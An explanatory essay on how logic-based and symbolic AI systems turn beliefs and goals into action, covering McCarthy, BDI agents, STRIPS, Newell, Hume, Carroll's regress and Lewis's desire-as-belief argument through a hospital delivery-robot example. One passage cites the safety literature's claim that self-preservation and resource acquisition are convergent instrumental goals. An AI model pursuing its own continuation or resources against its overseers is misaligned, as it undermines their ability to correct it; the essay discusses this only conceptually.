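# Motivation and goal-directedness in logic-based and symbolic AI systems

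## What logic-based systems, goals and motives are

A symbolic AI system is a program that keeps its knowledge as explicit, readable statements or rules and manipulates them by fixed procedures. In a logic-based system, the statements are sentences in a formal logic, and the procedures derive new sentences from old ones. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, first proposed this approach in 1959. His *Concepts of Logical AI* (2000) describes an agent that represents its world, its goals and its current situation as sentences, and decides what to do by inferring that some action suits its goals. Researchers who study motivation in such systems ask what makes them act on what they derive, and why they would act as their designers want.

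A computer can derive a sentence without acting on it. Suppose a hospital program holds a patient's record and a description of what each drug does. It correctly proves that an injection within the hour would save the patient, and it stores that conclusion. It then stops, without giving the injection or even warning anyone. The program has no bug, because it did everything its rules provide for. McCarthy (1989) made the general point in *Notes on Cognitive Theories of Motivation* that a program that only reasons never performs any external action, so a designer has to add a mechanism that turns beliefs into action.

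Human deliberation normally includes that mechanism. It is practical in its subject matter, since it concerns action. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) write in *Practical Reason* that it is also practical in its consequences, since thinking about what to do directly moves people to do it. The hospital program also reasons about action, but its reasoning does not lead it to act.

According to McCarthy, the simplest fix is to add a special form of sentence, *decide_to_do(x)*, and a subroutine that searches the program's beliefs for such sentences. If it finds one, and *x* names something the program can do at once, the subroutine does it. Without the subroutine, a sentence like *decide_to_do(inject)* causes no action. The subroutine also never acts if the program's axioms (the statements it starts from) don't mention *decide_to_do*, because then no conclusion will mention it either.

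### A hospital robot and its parts

Most of the questions about motivation already arise for a fairly simple robot that must bring medicine from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward. It can drive between the two, pick up a package and put one down. Its battery drains as it drives, there is a charging dock in the corridor, and staff can switch it off. *Acting with Reasoning*, part of an online AI textbook at artint.info, describes a similar delivery robot. That robot could have general goals of keeping a laboratory clean and not damaging itself or other objects, and be assigned particular deliveries while it runs.

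The robot's knowledge base is the store of statements it treats as true, for instance "the medicine is in the pharmacy". An inference rule is a procedure that adds a new statement when others of the right form are present. From "the medicine is in the pharmacy" and "everything in the pharmacy is behind a locked door", the robot gets "the medicine is behind a locked door". Only the store changes. A production rule has the form "if condition, then action" and fires when its condition holds: "if the battery is below 20 percent, drive to the dock". This time the robot moves, because the program that runs the rules passes the action on to the wheels. (Many production rules merely edit the store, so the label alone does not settle whether a rule moves anything.)

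A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to one where a stated goal holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the classical version of the problem comes from work by Herbert Simon in the 1960s. It consists of an initial situation, a goal, and a limited set of actions, each with preconditions and effects. If the goal is "the medicine is on the ward", the robot's planner returns "drive to the pharmacy, pick up the medicine, drive to the ward, put it down". The drive to the pharmacy comes first because picking up the medicine has the precondition that the robot is where the medicine is. The planner only returns this list, and another component has to execute it, so the hospital program's gap is still there, one step later.

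The earliest expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement in a narrow field, consisted entirely of procedural rules. Later designs moved background facts into a separate knowledge base, so that a single statement could serve many uses and the system could explain its conclusions. The change also affects motivation, because a fact that was once part of an instruction now does nothing until another part of the program uses it.

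Rules and planners also fail in different ways. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes designs built on condition-action rules as quick, but brittle when a task needs look-ahead or depends on something the sensors do not show. A robot with the battery rule above would turn back two metres short of the ward, still carrying the medicine. A planner could work out that the robot has enough charge for the last two metres, but its plan becomes outdated if somebody locks a door after the search has finished. Nowaczyk considers hybrids the most practical template, with rules for fast reactions and a planning layer that supplies goals and constraints.

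### Belief, desire, goal and intention

For McCarthy, a program's beliefs are the sentences in one distinguished data structure, and they are called beliefs because of how they function. He thought some of the philosophical dispute about what counts as a belief was idle, because a designer can classify certain entities as beliefs or not, according to convenience. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, define beliefs as the agent's own view of its environment, which may be partial or inaccurate. If a pharmacist moved the medicine five minutes ago and the robot didn't detect it, the robot still believes the medicine is on the old shelf.

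A desire is a state of affairs that the system represents as wanted, whether or not it is doing anything about it. McCarthy showed what this representation adds by comparing two versions of a program that eats. The first has a single axiom:

$$\textit{empty\_stomach} \rightarrow \textit{decide\_to\_do}(\textit{eat})$$

This works like a reflex. A user who asked the program whether it was hungry would not get a yes, because no such sentence is in its database. The other version breaks the axiom in two:

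$$\textit{empty\_stomach} \wedge \textit{other conditions} \rightarrow \textit{want}(\textit{eat})$$

$$\textit{want}(\textit{eat}) \wedge \textit{other conditions} \rightarrow \textit{decide\_to\_do}(\textit{eat})$$

Once the desire is a separate step, an empty stomach need not produce it, and it need not lead straight to a meal. McCarthy held that this step is not logically fundamental but may be essential in practice. For example, with *want(deliver)* in its store, the robot can charge its battery and still have the delivery on record when it leaves the dock. A robot with only the reflex would make the delivery after charging only if the ward's request were still there or came in again.

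A goal is a condition that the system's procedures work to make or keep true, though many writers, including Agiollo and Omicini, treat "goal" and "desire" as nearly the same thing. An intention is a goal or plan that the system has committed to and does not reconsider at every step. Desires may conflict, but the set of adopted intentions has to be consistent. If two wards request the last package of the same drug, the robot can desire both deliveries but intend only one. Nowaczyk points out that agents which stick to an intention while conditions hold are more predictable and switch back and forth less. Without that commitment, a robot might turn round in the corridor each time a new request arrived. BDI, short for belief, desire and intention, is a family of agent logics and programs that grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planning agents.

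Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, found that programs written in BDI agent languages sometimes don't state the goal behind an agent's behaviour. A plan in these languages has a trigger, a context that must hold before the plan can start, and a body of actions and subgoals (intermediate conditions on the way to the goal). The trigger can be a new goal, but it can also be a bare event such as "low battery", in which case the robot drives to the dock and the program doesn't record why. Only the designer knows that the trip serves a maintenance goal, which is a standing goal to keep a condition true, such as a battery level above some threshold. An achievement goal, such as getting the medicine to the ward, is over once its condition holds.

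Bordini and colleagues propose that every plan include an explicit goal condition, and that the interpreter drop the plan once the agent believes that condition is true. So if the robot learns that a nurse has already carried the medicine up, it abandons the errand, including any subgoals it had started on. A robot that merely works through the steps of a triggered plan can't make this check, because its plan doesn't state the errand's goal.

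### Terminal goals, instrumental goals and capability

The robot goes to the pharmacy only because the medicine is there. Being in the pharmacy is an instrumental goal, one the robot pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Having the medicine on the ward is its terminal goal, which it pursues for its own sake only in the sense that it serves no further goal in the system. For the hospital, delivery is a means to a patient's recovery. But unless someone represents the patient in the robot's goals, the robot will deliver the medicine even if the patient went home that morning.

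Some instrumental goals, usually called convergent instrumental goals, would serve a great many terminal goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists self-preservation, resource acquisition and self-improvement as examples. A simpler example is keeping a battery charged, which is useful for almost any errand. A programmer can install this as a standing goal, or a planner can derive it as a subgoal of a particular delivery. An observer watching that delivery might not be able to tell which had happened.

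A system's capabilities are the outcomes its procedures could bring about if someone directed them to. A motive is whatever in the system produces, ranks or selects its goals. If the robot's goal were changed from "the medicine is on the ward" to "the medicine is in the loading bay", it could use the same map, planner and gripper to steal the medicine competently. The textbook's agent likewise takes its goals and its abilities as separate inputs. Everitt and colleagues adopt a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, without specifying which goals. They go on to discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which makes the much stronger claim that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. The robot is too simple to be much evidence for this thesis.

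Goal-directedness is the degree to which pursuing a goal explains a system's behaviour as circumstances change. If a trolley blocks the corridor, a robot that replays a recorded route will stop, while a robot with a planner can look for another way round. The goal therefore explains more of the planning robot's behaviour. Measuring this is an open problem, and the proposals in the *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* differ even on what a goal is.

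### Three questions in one "why"

Suppose the robot arrives on the ward with a box of insulin and a visitor asks why. The visitor may want to know what caused the trip. A statement that the ward had run out of insulin entered the knowledge base, a rule turned it into a delivery goal, the planner found a route, and a controller ran the motors. Or the question may be whether the trip was justified, which depends on whether the ward needs insulin. It may also be about where the goal came from: a nurse's request, perhaps, or a standing rule that a programmer wrote years ago. (Nowaczyk names users, alerts and policies as the usual origins.)

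An action can have a cause but no justification. *Reasons for Action* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but nothing justifies it. The robot is in a milder version of Othello's position if it makes a delivery because a faulty stock sensor reports an empty shelf. The delivery can be fully explained by its causes, but there is no good reason for it. The hospital program that proved the injection would work is the reverse case, since it had good reason to act but nothing that would cause it to. Neither the cause nor the justification establishes where the goal came from, because an intruder on the hospital network could have planted a request identical to a nurse's.

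Philosophers usually add another category, the motivating reason, which is the consideration in light of which someone acts. It has no obvious counterpart in the robot. For Othello, it is the supposed infidelity itself. On an influential view, an agent who acts for a reason must take something to count in favour of the act. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a person who is simply disposed to turn on a radio and sees nothing to be said for doing so. This person does not seem to be acting for a reason. On its own, the rule "if the battery is low, drive to the dock" looks a lot like that disposition. A robot that also represents the goal of staying charged, and derives that driving to the dock serves it, has something closer to a consideration in favour. Whether that is close enough depends on what it takes to see an action as worth doing, which philosophers have not settled for people either.

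### Symbolic methods in 2026

Symbolic methods remain in use, often as one part of a larger system. Proof checkers such as Lean are entirely symbolic. They accept a proof only if each step follows by a fixed rule, whether a person or a program wrote it. They are also the clearest example of a system that, like the hospital program, reaches conclusions without acting on them. A checker could certify that a bridge design will fail under load, but it would do nothing to prevent the failure.

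Agent programming languages are still under development, mostly in universities. Bordini and colleagues built their extended plans into two existing platforms, Jason and ASTRA, and first presented the work as a short abstract in 2020. Many newer projects add learned components to a BDI design, for example a neural network or language model that handles perception or part of the reasoning. Agiollo and Omicini report dozens of new frameworks of this kind every year. These are research proposals, so the count gives little idea of how many are running in hospitals or factories. Agiollo and Omicini also object to the habit, among people who build agents from language models, of dropping explicit beliefs, goals and intentions as unnecessary. They think this harms the engineering.

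Some designs use a language model to break up the task and send some pieces to symbolic modules, such as a calculator or a database. Others put explicit checks around the model. Nowaczyk describes an illustrative agent that manages the power systems of a fleet of autonomous vehicles. A goal manager turns an over-temperature alert into a diagnosis task. A planner, often a generative model, then drafts a hypothesis and a series of steps, such as fetching thermal maps and running a simulation. A verifier compares the draft with known failure modes and company policy, and a supervisor component either authorises a reversible command or halts and calls a human. The goal comes from the alert and the goal manager. The learned model strongly influences how the agent pursues that goal, but explicit rules determine which of the model's proposals the agent carries out.

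## The view that reasoning alone never produces action

The hospital program proved that an injection would save a patient, and then stopped. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view of human action would explain why. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he held that reason alone can never produce an action, because the impulse to act comes from a passion and reason only directs it. He argued that reason discovers causes and effects, such as that a drug lowers a fever. Someone who cares about neither the drug nor the fever can learn this without becoming any more inclined to act.

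Hume's passions include some very mild ones. In his later *A Dissertation on the Passions*, he wrote that what people praise as "reason" in moral talk is itself a calm and general passion that takes a distant view. David Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief II*, suggested calling all the passions "desires" and taking reason to be the faculty that regulates belief. Hume's doctrine is then that our actions serve our desires according to our beliefs. This version doesn't mention feelings, so we can ask whether it holds for machines.

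Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, thought that it does. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), he read Hume as making a point about design: a machine with plenty of facts and great skill at reasoning would still do nothing without an added mechanism that selects what to do. (Sloman also had a proposal about how a system's architecture could generate its motives.)

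For a program, the view that reasoning alone never produces action is nearly true by definition. If reasoning means adding sentences to a store, then reasoning can't move anything. Hume's claim about people is more contentious, because human reasoning may involve more than adding beliefs to a store. But even for programs, it isn't obvious why a designer couldn't produce action by adding the right sentence.

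### Carroll's regress

Lewis Carroll, the author of the Alice books, showed that extra sentences can't even make a reasoner draw a conclusion. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has the Tortoise present two premises and a conclusion from Euclid:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

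The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks him to grant C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it and has Achilles write it in his notebook, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then asks him to grant D, the statement that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too, and points out that they will need E. When the narrator comes back some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

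Achilles fails to persuade the Tortoise because he only offers more statements. A and B already entail Z, and C only states that they do. The Tortoise never infers the conclusion from the premises, and adding another premise cannot make him do so. A programmer could recreate the Tortoise's situation by saving A, B and C in a file that no program reads. Adding D to the file would not produce Z, but running a short inference rule that adds Z whenever A and B are present would.

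Philosophers disagree about the story's lesson. Engel (2004), in *Dummett, Achilles and the Tortoise*, counts at least four morals that people have drawn from it, whether or not Carroll intended them. Some philosophers have connected it with reasoning about means and ends. Suppose the delivery robot has the goal of getting medicine to the ward and believes that it must drive to the pharmacy first, but doesn't drive. A designer might add the sentence "take the necessary means to your goals", and the robot could still fail to drive. Brunero (2005) criticises two earlier accounts of this connection. On his own account, being rational about means involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the means to it.

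This complicates Hume's account, because if a desire is just another stored item, adding one to the robot will not make it move either.

### The "fuzzle" example

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, extended Carroll's regress from inference to action. In *Created Already In Motion* (2008), he imagines a mind that, unlike Carroll's Tortoise, does draw inferences. It believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, pulling the toddler off is "fuzzle". It also believes that a toddler is on the tracks, so it infers that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle.

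Whether the mind then acts depends on whether it has what Yudkowsky calls a dynamic, which is something that happens inside a system, as opposed to data the system stores. When the mind's beliefs include "X is fuzzle", it has to send X to its action system. The nonsense word is useful because "good" would make this step look automatic, since most people who think an act is good feel some pull towards it.

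Yudkowsky considers two ways of arguing the mind into having the dynamic. The first is to give it the belief that if its beliefs include "X is fuzzle", then sending X to the action system is fuzzle. From this the mind can infer that sending "pull the toddler off" to the action system is fuzzle. But it only stores that conclusion as another belief, and does not pull the toddler off the tracks.

The other way is to prove to the mind that minds with the dynamic are more fuzzle than minds without it. The mind could accept the proof and remain as it was, unless it already replaces its own source code with whatever code it believes to be more fuzzle. An argument can therefore give a self-modifying program a new link between belief and action only if the program's beliefs about code already cause changes to its code. This is why Yudkowsky thinks a mind has to be "created already in motion".

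### Whether the mechanism needs another mechanism

A reader called Ari objected in a comment on the essay that the Tortoise's argument also applies to the dynamic. If the mind contains both "X is fuzzle" and the dynamic, Ari argued, it needs a second dynamic that tells it to run the first, and a third that tells it to run the second.

The reply in the thread was that a dynamic is a process, not a statement. The objection treats the dynamic as another premise, which has no effect until something consults it. That would be true of a description of the dynamic, and Yudkowsky added a note that his own written description is not a dynamic, because text on a page does nothing by itself. But a running subroutine acts without being consulted, as a thermostat's metal strip bends when the room warms up without needing an instruction.

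A better version of the objection is that a subroutine is also stored text. An interpreter may have to read it, and the interpreter is itself a program that something else has to run. Another reader of the essay made the related point that the difference between telling a programmable mind something and setting it in motion is not clear-cut. This seems correct, since what counts as data at one level of a computer is often a mechanism at another.

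However, unlike Achilles' chain, this one ends. Below the interpreter is machine code, and below that are circuits, which switch because of the voltages across them. Achilles can't finish because every step he adds is another statement that the Tortoise has to apply. Ari also noted that some computers can program themselves and others can't, and that programming can't turn one kind into the other.

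Philosophers draw a related distinction between accepting a rule as a guide to action and accepting it as a mere truth. In *Rules and Self-Citation*, Simchen considers a defence of the Tortoise's scepticism based on this distinction and finds it unsatisfactory. He prefers to think of rules as representations of behaviour that people use for various theoretical and practical purposes, and argues that the regress then never starts. Source code fits this description quite well, since a programmer can read a line of code to predict what the robot will do, or compile the same line to make the robot do it.

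### McCarthy's program, step by step

McCarthy wrote his 1989 notes after hearing a visiting philosopher lecture at Stanford on how motivation divides between beliefs and desires. He approached the question as a designer who wants a program to do what it thinks will satisfy its desires.

In his program, sensors add sentences describing what they detect to the data structures, so a gauge reading might produce *empty_stomach*. Some of the program's inferences are nonmonotonic, so it can withdraw a conclusion when it learns more. In the two-axiom version, the "other conditions" allow for exceptions. The program might infer *want(eat)* only if it has no reason to fast, and *decide_to_do(eat)* only if there is food within reach. The subroutine then carries out the decision. It would ignore *decide_to_do(end_hunger)* because ending hunger is not an action the program can perform directly.

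McCarthy's program needs both the subroutine and the axioms that mention *decide_to_do*. Without the subroutine, nothing would carry out the decision, and *decide_to_do(eat)* would stay in the store, like "fuzzle" in a mind without the dynamic. This is the gap that Carroll points to, once Yudkowsky extends it to action. Hume points to a different gap, the lack of anything that leads from facts to a decision. The program would have this gap if it lacked the axioms, much like Hume's person who cares about neither the drug nor the fever.

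McCarthy didn't think it mattered much how a designer divides the work between the knowledge base and the code. The subroutine could look directly for sentences of the form *want(x)*, and the designer could drop *decide_to_do*. Or the code could run the eating routine whenever the gauge reads empty, with nothing about eating in the knowledge base. McCarthy granted that the various ways of connecting belief to action correspond somewhat to philosophers' positions on motivation, but they seemed to him so nearly equivalent that much of the argument over which is right was irrelevant.

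This is also why he thought the line between belief and desire is largely a matter of convenience. The sentence *want(eat)* sits in the data structure that holds the program's beliefs, so it is a belief by McCarthy's definition. But hunger produces it and it leads to eating, as one would expect of a desire. A designer who knows where the sentence is stored and what it does learns little more by asking whether it is "really" a belief or a desire.

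The designs respond to an empty stomach in the same way, but they differ in other ways that a designer would care about. If *want(eat)* is in the knowledge base, the program can report it and use it in further inferences, and an operator can override it by adding a sentence. Only a programmer can change the link from gauge to eating if it is in the code.

The desires McCarthy describes operate fairly independently of one another. He noted that some philosophers would instead make them all subordinate to a general desire for welfare, but his draft breaks off partway through his explanation of how to handle this. One obvious way is to add an axiom that the program wants whatever it believes would promote its welfare. Its wants would then follow directly from its beliefs about what is good for it, and it would be tempting to say that those beliefs are its desires.

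### Lewis on desire as belief

In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis (1999) defended the Humean thesis that desire alone moves us. He considered an apparent counterexample in which a philosophy department has to choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend and would be a pleasant colleague. Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane, against everything you seem to want, because you believe it would be good for Meane to get the job. Lewis replied that you also have a desire to hire the best candidate. This desire is "cold", meaning that it comes without enthusiasm, but it can still move you.

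His opponent could respond that the cold desire is nothing over and above the belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis turned this into a precise claim, the desire-as-belief thesis: a rational agent desires something exactly as much as the agent believes that it would be good. Let $V(A)$ be how much the agent desires that $A$ is true, on a scale from 0 to 1, let $G_A$ be the statement that $A$ would be good, and let $P$ be the agent's degree of belief. Then

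$$V(A) = P(G_A)$$

Lewis argued that this conflicts with decision theory. He used a version by Richard Jeffrey, in which the value of $A$ is the average value of the various ways in which $A$ could come true, weighted by how likely each is if $A$ is true. As Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, explains, learning that $A$ is true leaves these weights alone, because they already assume $A$. So if the agent's values for complete outcomes stay fixed, learning $A$ doesn't change how much the agent desires $A$. Philosophers call this condition Invariance. Combined with the desire-as-belief thesis, it implies that

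$$P(G_A \mid A) = P(G_A)$$

In words, the news that $A$ is true must never affect how strongly the agent believes that $A$ is good.

To illustrate the problem with numbers, let $A$ be "the patient gets the injection". Suppose the hospital program initially assigns equal probability to four possibilities, then receives the information that at least one of $A$ and $G_A$ is true.

| | Before | After |
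|---|---|---|
| Patient gets the injection, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Patient gets the injection, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Patient doesn't get it, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Patient doesn't get it, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Belief that the injection is good** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **The same, given that the patient gets it** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Before the news, the two bottom rows agree. The news rules out the fourth possibility, and standard Bayesian updating divides its probability equally among the other three. The desire-as-belief thesis then implies that the program should desire the injection to degree 2/3. If the program then learns that the patient is getting the injection, its desire should fall to 1/2. But Invariance implies that this information can't change the desire. Lewis concluded that the thesis was false, since he wasn't willing to give up Bayesian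 updating.

Later writers have disputed nearly every part of this argument. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, point out that the troublesome news mixes facts with values. If an agent's beliefs about what happens are probabilistically independent of its beliefs about what is good, it can learn any purely factual statement without a conflict between the thesis and Invariance. When the two kinds of belief depend on each other, Bradley and List see no reason to expect Invariance to hold. If a doctor's order for an injection is evidence that the injection is good, it makes sense for the program's desire to change when it learns that the patient is getting the injection.

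Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, keeps Invariance and rejects the table. He argues that, if the thesis is true, an agent's confidence that $A$ is good just is its confidence that things will turn out well given $A$. That number already assumes $A$, so learning $A$ can't change it. Lewis's argument treats $A$ and $G_A$ as logically independent, and on Campbell's view this assumes that the thesis is false. (Campbell notes that Lewis could fall back on his own earlier work, which purports to show that no statement can behave in the way that $G_A$ would have to. That work is controversial.)

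*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) avoids the conflict by letting what "good" refers to vary with the agent's state of mind, so that $G_A$ can change when the agent's beliefs do. Lewis had seen this possibility but thought that avoiding the conflict this way was too easy to count as a victory.

The simple thesis has another problem, which doesn't depend on Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, imagine that your friends Ann and Bob have fallen off a boat. You are 90 percent sure that it would be good to save Ann, and just as sure about Bob. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, but the thesis would then require you to be 180 percent sure that saving both would be good. If you were instead 95 percent sure, the thesis would make saving both only about 5 percent more desirable than saving Ann alone. The thesis fails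 here because your confidence that something is good doesn't measure how good it is. I think this example is more damaging than Lewis's proof, because it relies on much less machinery.

The usual repair, from *Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome 1991), is that a rational agent's degree of desire for something equals its expected goodness, which depends on how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this. Bradley and Stefánsson find it consistent with decision theory as long as the content of statements about value isn't fixed. The dispute continues because *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* (Nissan-Rozen 2015) shows that the proposal conflicts with three other reasonable conditions in all but trivial cases.

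None of this weakens McCarthy's position much. His *want(eat)* is either in the store or not, so it has no degree that could fail to match a probability. (Bradley and Stefánsson mention a similar negative result, by John Collins, for beliefs without degrees.) More importantly, McCarthy said only that a designer could classify such a sentence as a belief, not that it means that eating is good. Lewis's argument matters more to a designer who gives each sentence a probability and wants to infer the program's desires from its confidence in sentences like "the injection is good". That designer would at least have to replace the simple thesis with something like Broome's.

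Even if desires are beliefs, something has to connect them to action. Alex Gregory's *Desire as Belief* (2021) defends the view that to desire something is to believe you have a reason to bring it about. But Gregory accepts that such a belief only disposes people to be motivated. A soldier may judge that he has most reason to charge the enemy and feel no motivation to do it. The disposition depends on how the soldier's mind works, and a program doesn't acquire it by storing a sentence that expresses the same belief. If a designer gave the hospital program the belief that it had a reason to inject the patient, it would still need a subroutine to act on that belief.

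### What the mechanism has to contain

The argument for an added mechanism puts almost no limit on what the mechanism makes a system do. McCarthy's subroutine would carry out *decide_to_do(discard_medicine)* as reliably as a decision to deliver it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay observed that "fuzzle" can't simply mean "morally right", since all we know about fuzzle things is that the mind sends them to its action system. The word might as well mean "chosen". Another reader complained that having to start somewhere doesn't mean you have started in the right place. Both are right, and most of the problem in designing the hospital robot is deciding what it should start with.

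It's also unclear how complex the added part must be. Suppose McCarthy's program concludes *decide_to_do(eat)* and *decide_to_do(deliver)* at the same moment but can't do both. The subroutine has no way to choose between them. A designer could put priorities into the "other conditions" of each axiom, so that the program decides to eat only if it has no urgent delivery. But with 20 independent desires, 190 pairs might conflict, and each new desire adds more. A ranking of desires would be more compact, though someone would have to say where the ranking comes from.

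A program that can always derive another sentence also needs some way to stop and act before the food is gone. It must drop *want(eat)* after the meal, or it will keep eating. And the program as described acts only on desires it can carry out immediately, so a desire for medicine on the ward would produce no action unless something worked out that the first step was to drive to the pharmacy.

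## The view that a goal and a search procedure are enough

In classical AI, a search procedure can work out the first step towards a distant goal, which McCarthy's program had no way to do. The view that grew up around such procedures is that a program with a good search procedure needs only a goal, written where the procedure will read it, and that having a motive is nothing more than this.

The goal can be an ordinary statement. "The medicine is on the ward" might be a belief, a question or a goal, depending on which part of the program uses it. *The Fox and the Crow*, a lecture from a university course on philosophy and AI, explains how a goal differs from a question. A program that treats the statement as a question checks whether it follows from the knowledge base, which it usually doesn't, because the medicine is still in the pharmacy. A program that treats it as a goal looks for actions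 that would make it true.

### From means-ends analysis to STRIPS

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, and J. C. Shaw developed the General Problem Solver in the late 1950s, which searches by means-ends analysis. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for an operator (a description of an action) that reduces differences of that kind. If it can't apply the operator yet, it sets a subgoal of reaching a state where it can, and works on that subgoal the same way.

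STRIPS, a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, combined this strategy with logic. A simple table is enough to describe the state of most puzzles, but a robot needs a large number of facts about objects, open spaces and boundaries. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, therefore represented each state of the world as a set of formulas in first-order logic. Goals are formulas too. The task "push a box to place b" becomes

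$$\exists u\,(\textit{BOX}(u) \wedge \textit{AT}(u,b))$$

which means that some box is at *b*. Any box will do.

Each operator has preconditions, a delete list of statements that stop being true when the robot acts, and an add list of statements that become true. STRIPS leaves everything else unchanged. An earlier planner by Cordell Green planned entirely by proving theorems, and it needed extra axioms stating, for example, that objects stay put when the robot drives somewhere. After every imagined drive, it might have to prove again that a box had not moved.

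STRIPS uses its theorem prover only to answer questions about one state at a time. To test whether it has reached the goal, it tries to prove the goal formula from the statements that describe the state. If the proof succeeds, the search is over. If it doesn't, the planner uses what is missing from the unfinished proof as the difference to reduce.

The hospital robot needs three operators:

| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
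|---|---|---|---|
| *drive(x, y)* | robot at *x* | robot at *x* | robot at *y* |
| *pick_up(p, x)* | robot at *x*, *p* at *x*, gripper empty | *p* at *x*, gripper empty | holding *p* |
| *put_down(p, x)* | robot at *x*, holding *p* | holding *p* | *p* at *x*, gripper empty |

At the start, the robot is at the dock, the medicine is at the pharmacy and the gripper is empty. The goal is "medicine at ward". The planner then reasons as follows:

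1. The goal test fails. The operator *put_down(medicine, ward)* would add the missing statement, but it requires the robot to be at the ward and holding the medicine.
2. The planner takes "holding medicine" as its first subgoal. *pick_up(medicine, pharmacy)* would achieve it, and the only precondition that fails is "robot at pharmacy".
3. *drive(dock, pharmacy)* would put the robot there, and its precondition already holds. The planner applies it to the model, and can then apply *pick_up(medicine, pharmacy)* as well.
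4. The planner returns to *put_down*. The robot is now holding the medicine but isn't at the ward, so the planner applies *drive(pharmacy, ward)*.
5. It applies *put_down(medicine, ward)*, and the goal test succeeds.

The plan is to drive to the pharmacy, pick up the medicine, drive to the ward and put it down. If the planner had taken "robot at ward" as its first subgoal, it might have sent the robot to the ward, then to the pharmacy and then back. The goal test would accept that plan too, because it checks only the final state.

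So far the robot hasn't moved. Nilsson and Fikes distinguished an operator, which the planner applies to its model, from the associated routine, which makes the robot act. So a goal and a search procedure are not quite enough, since something has to run the routines, much as McCarthy's subroutine carried out *decide_to_do* sentences. People who hold that a goal and a search procedure are enough tend to take whatever runs the routines for granted. It is the same for every goal, so it can't explain why the robot goes to the ward and not to the laundry.

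The goal does explain this. If a designer deletes the goal but keeps the model and the operators, every state passes the goal test, including the present one, so the planner returns a plan with no steps. With the goal in place, the planner also returns an empty plan once the medicine has arrived.

The planner's notation lasted much longer than the robot. In a retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson recalled that for many years researchers in automatic planning often used the STRIPS framework to represent problems.

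### Newell's principle of rationality

The planner is one way of connecting knowledge to goals. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) tried to state what any such connection achieves, however it is programmed. He gave the paper as his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence and published a journal version in 1982. He proposed that we can describe an intelligent system purely by its knowledge, its goals and the actions it can take. A single law, the principle of rationality, governs its behaviour: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

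"Selects" here means only that the action joins a set of candidates. Suppose the robot can reach the ward through the corridor, the courtyard or the basement. Newell added a principle that all ways of reaching a goal are equally acceptable with respect to that goal, so all three routes are candidates. If the robot also has the goal of not waking patients, and only the courtyard and the basement are quiet, then under a further principle it prefers actions that serve both goals, which leaves those two routes. A third goal of saving battery might decide between them.

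But the candidate sets may have nothing in common. Newell illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king makes his daughter's lover choose between two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a beautiful woman he will have to marry. The princess learns which is which and signals a door to him. She wants him to live, but she doesn't want her rival to have him. We could know everything she knows and still be unable to predict her signal. Newell thought the dilemma was hers and not a fault in the theory, because nothing guarantees that an agent's goals are compatible or that a higher principle can reconcile them.

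One could avoid such dilemmas by giving the agent a complete set of preferences over combinations of outcomes. Newell objected that the preferences would then specify every choice directly, and the agent's knowledge of how actions lead to goals would no longer explain what it does. He allowed extensions that deal with risk and some preferences between goals, but he didn't believe that any principle would determine the action in all cases.

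The principle also doesn't specify a mechanism, as Newell pointed out, so it is less useful for explaining the hospital program that proved an injection would save a patient and then stopped. If we attribute to the program the goal of saving the patient and the ability to inject, the principle implies that it will inject. It didn't, so we have to withdraw the goal or the ability. Newell defined knowledge as whatever we can attribute to an agent such that the principle lets us compute its behaviour. By that definition, an agent that never acts on what it knows is close to impossible, even though it is easy to write a program that never acts on what it has proved.

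Newell's account of goals is more helpful to a designer. He described a goal as a body of knowledge about a state of affairs in the environment. In a running program, it includes what the desired state is, the fact that it is desired, and often some record of useful methods and earlier attempts. The agent holds this knowledge separately from its other knowledge and strives to bring about the state it describes. If a programmer filed a sentence such as "medicine on the ward is desirable" with the stock records, it would not make the agent strive to get medicine to the ward.

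### Production rules and the designer's purpose

Some programs behave as if they had a goal but contain no representation of one. *The Fox and the Crow* describes a vacuum cleaner that works in two locations, A and B. It follows three rules: if its location is dirty, it sucks; if it is at A, it moves to B; and if it is at B, it moves to A. The lecture raises the question of whether the machine has a goal and, if so, what makes this true. Its designer wanted clean floors, but none of the rules includes clean floors as a goal.

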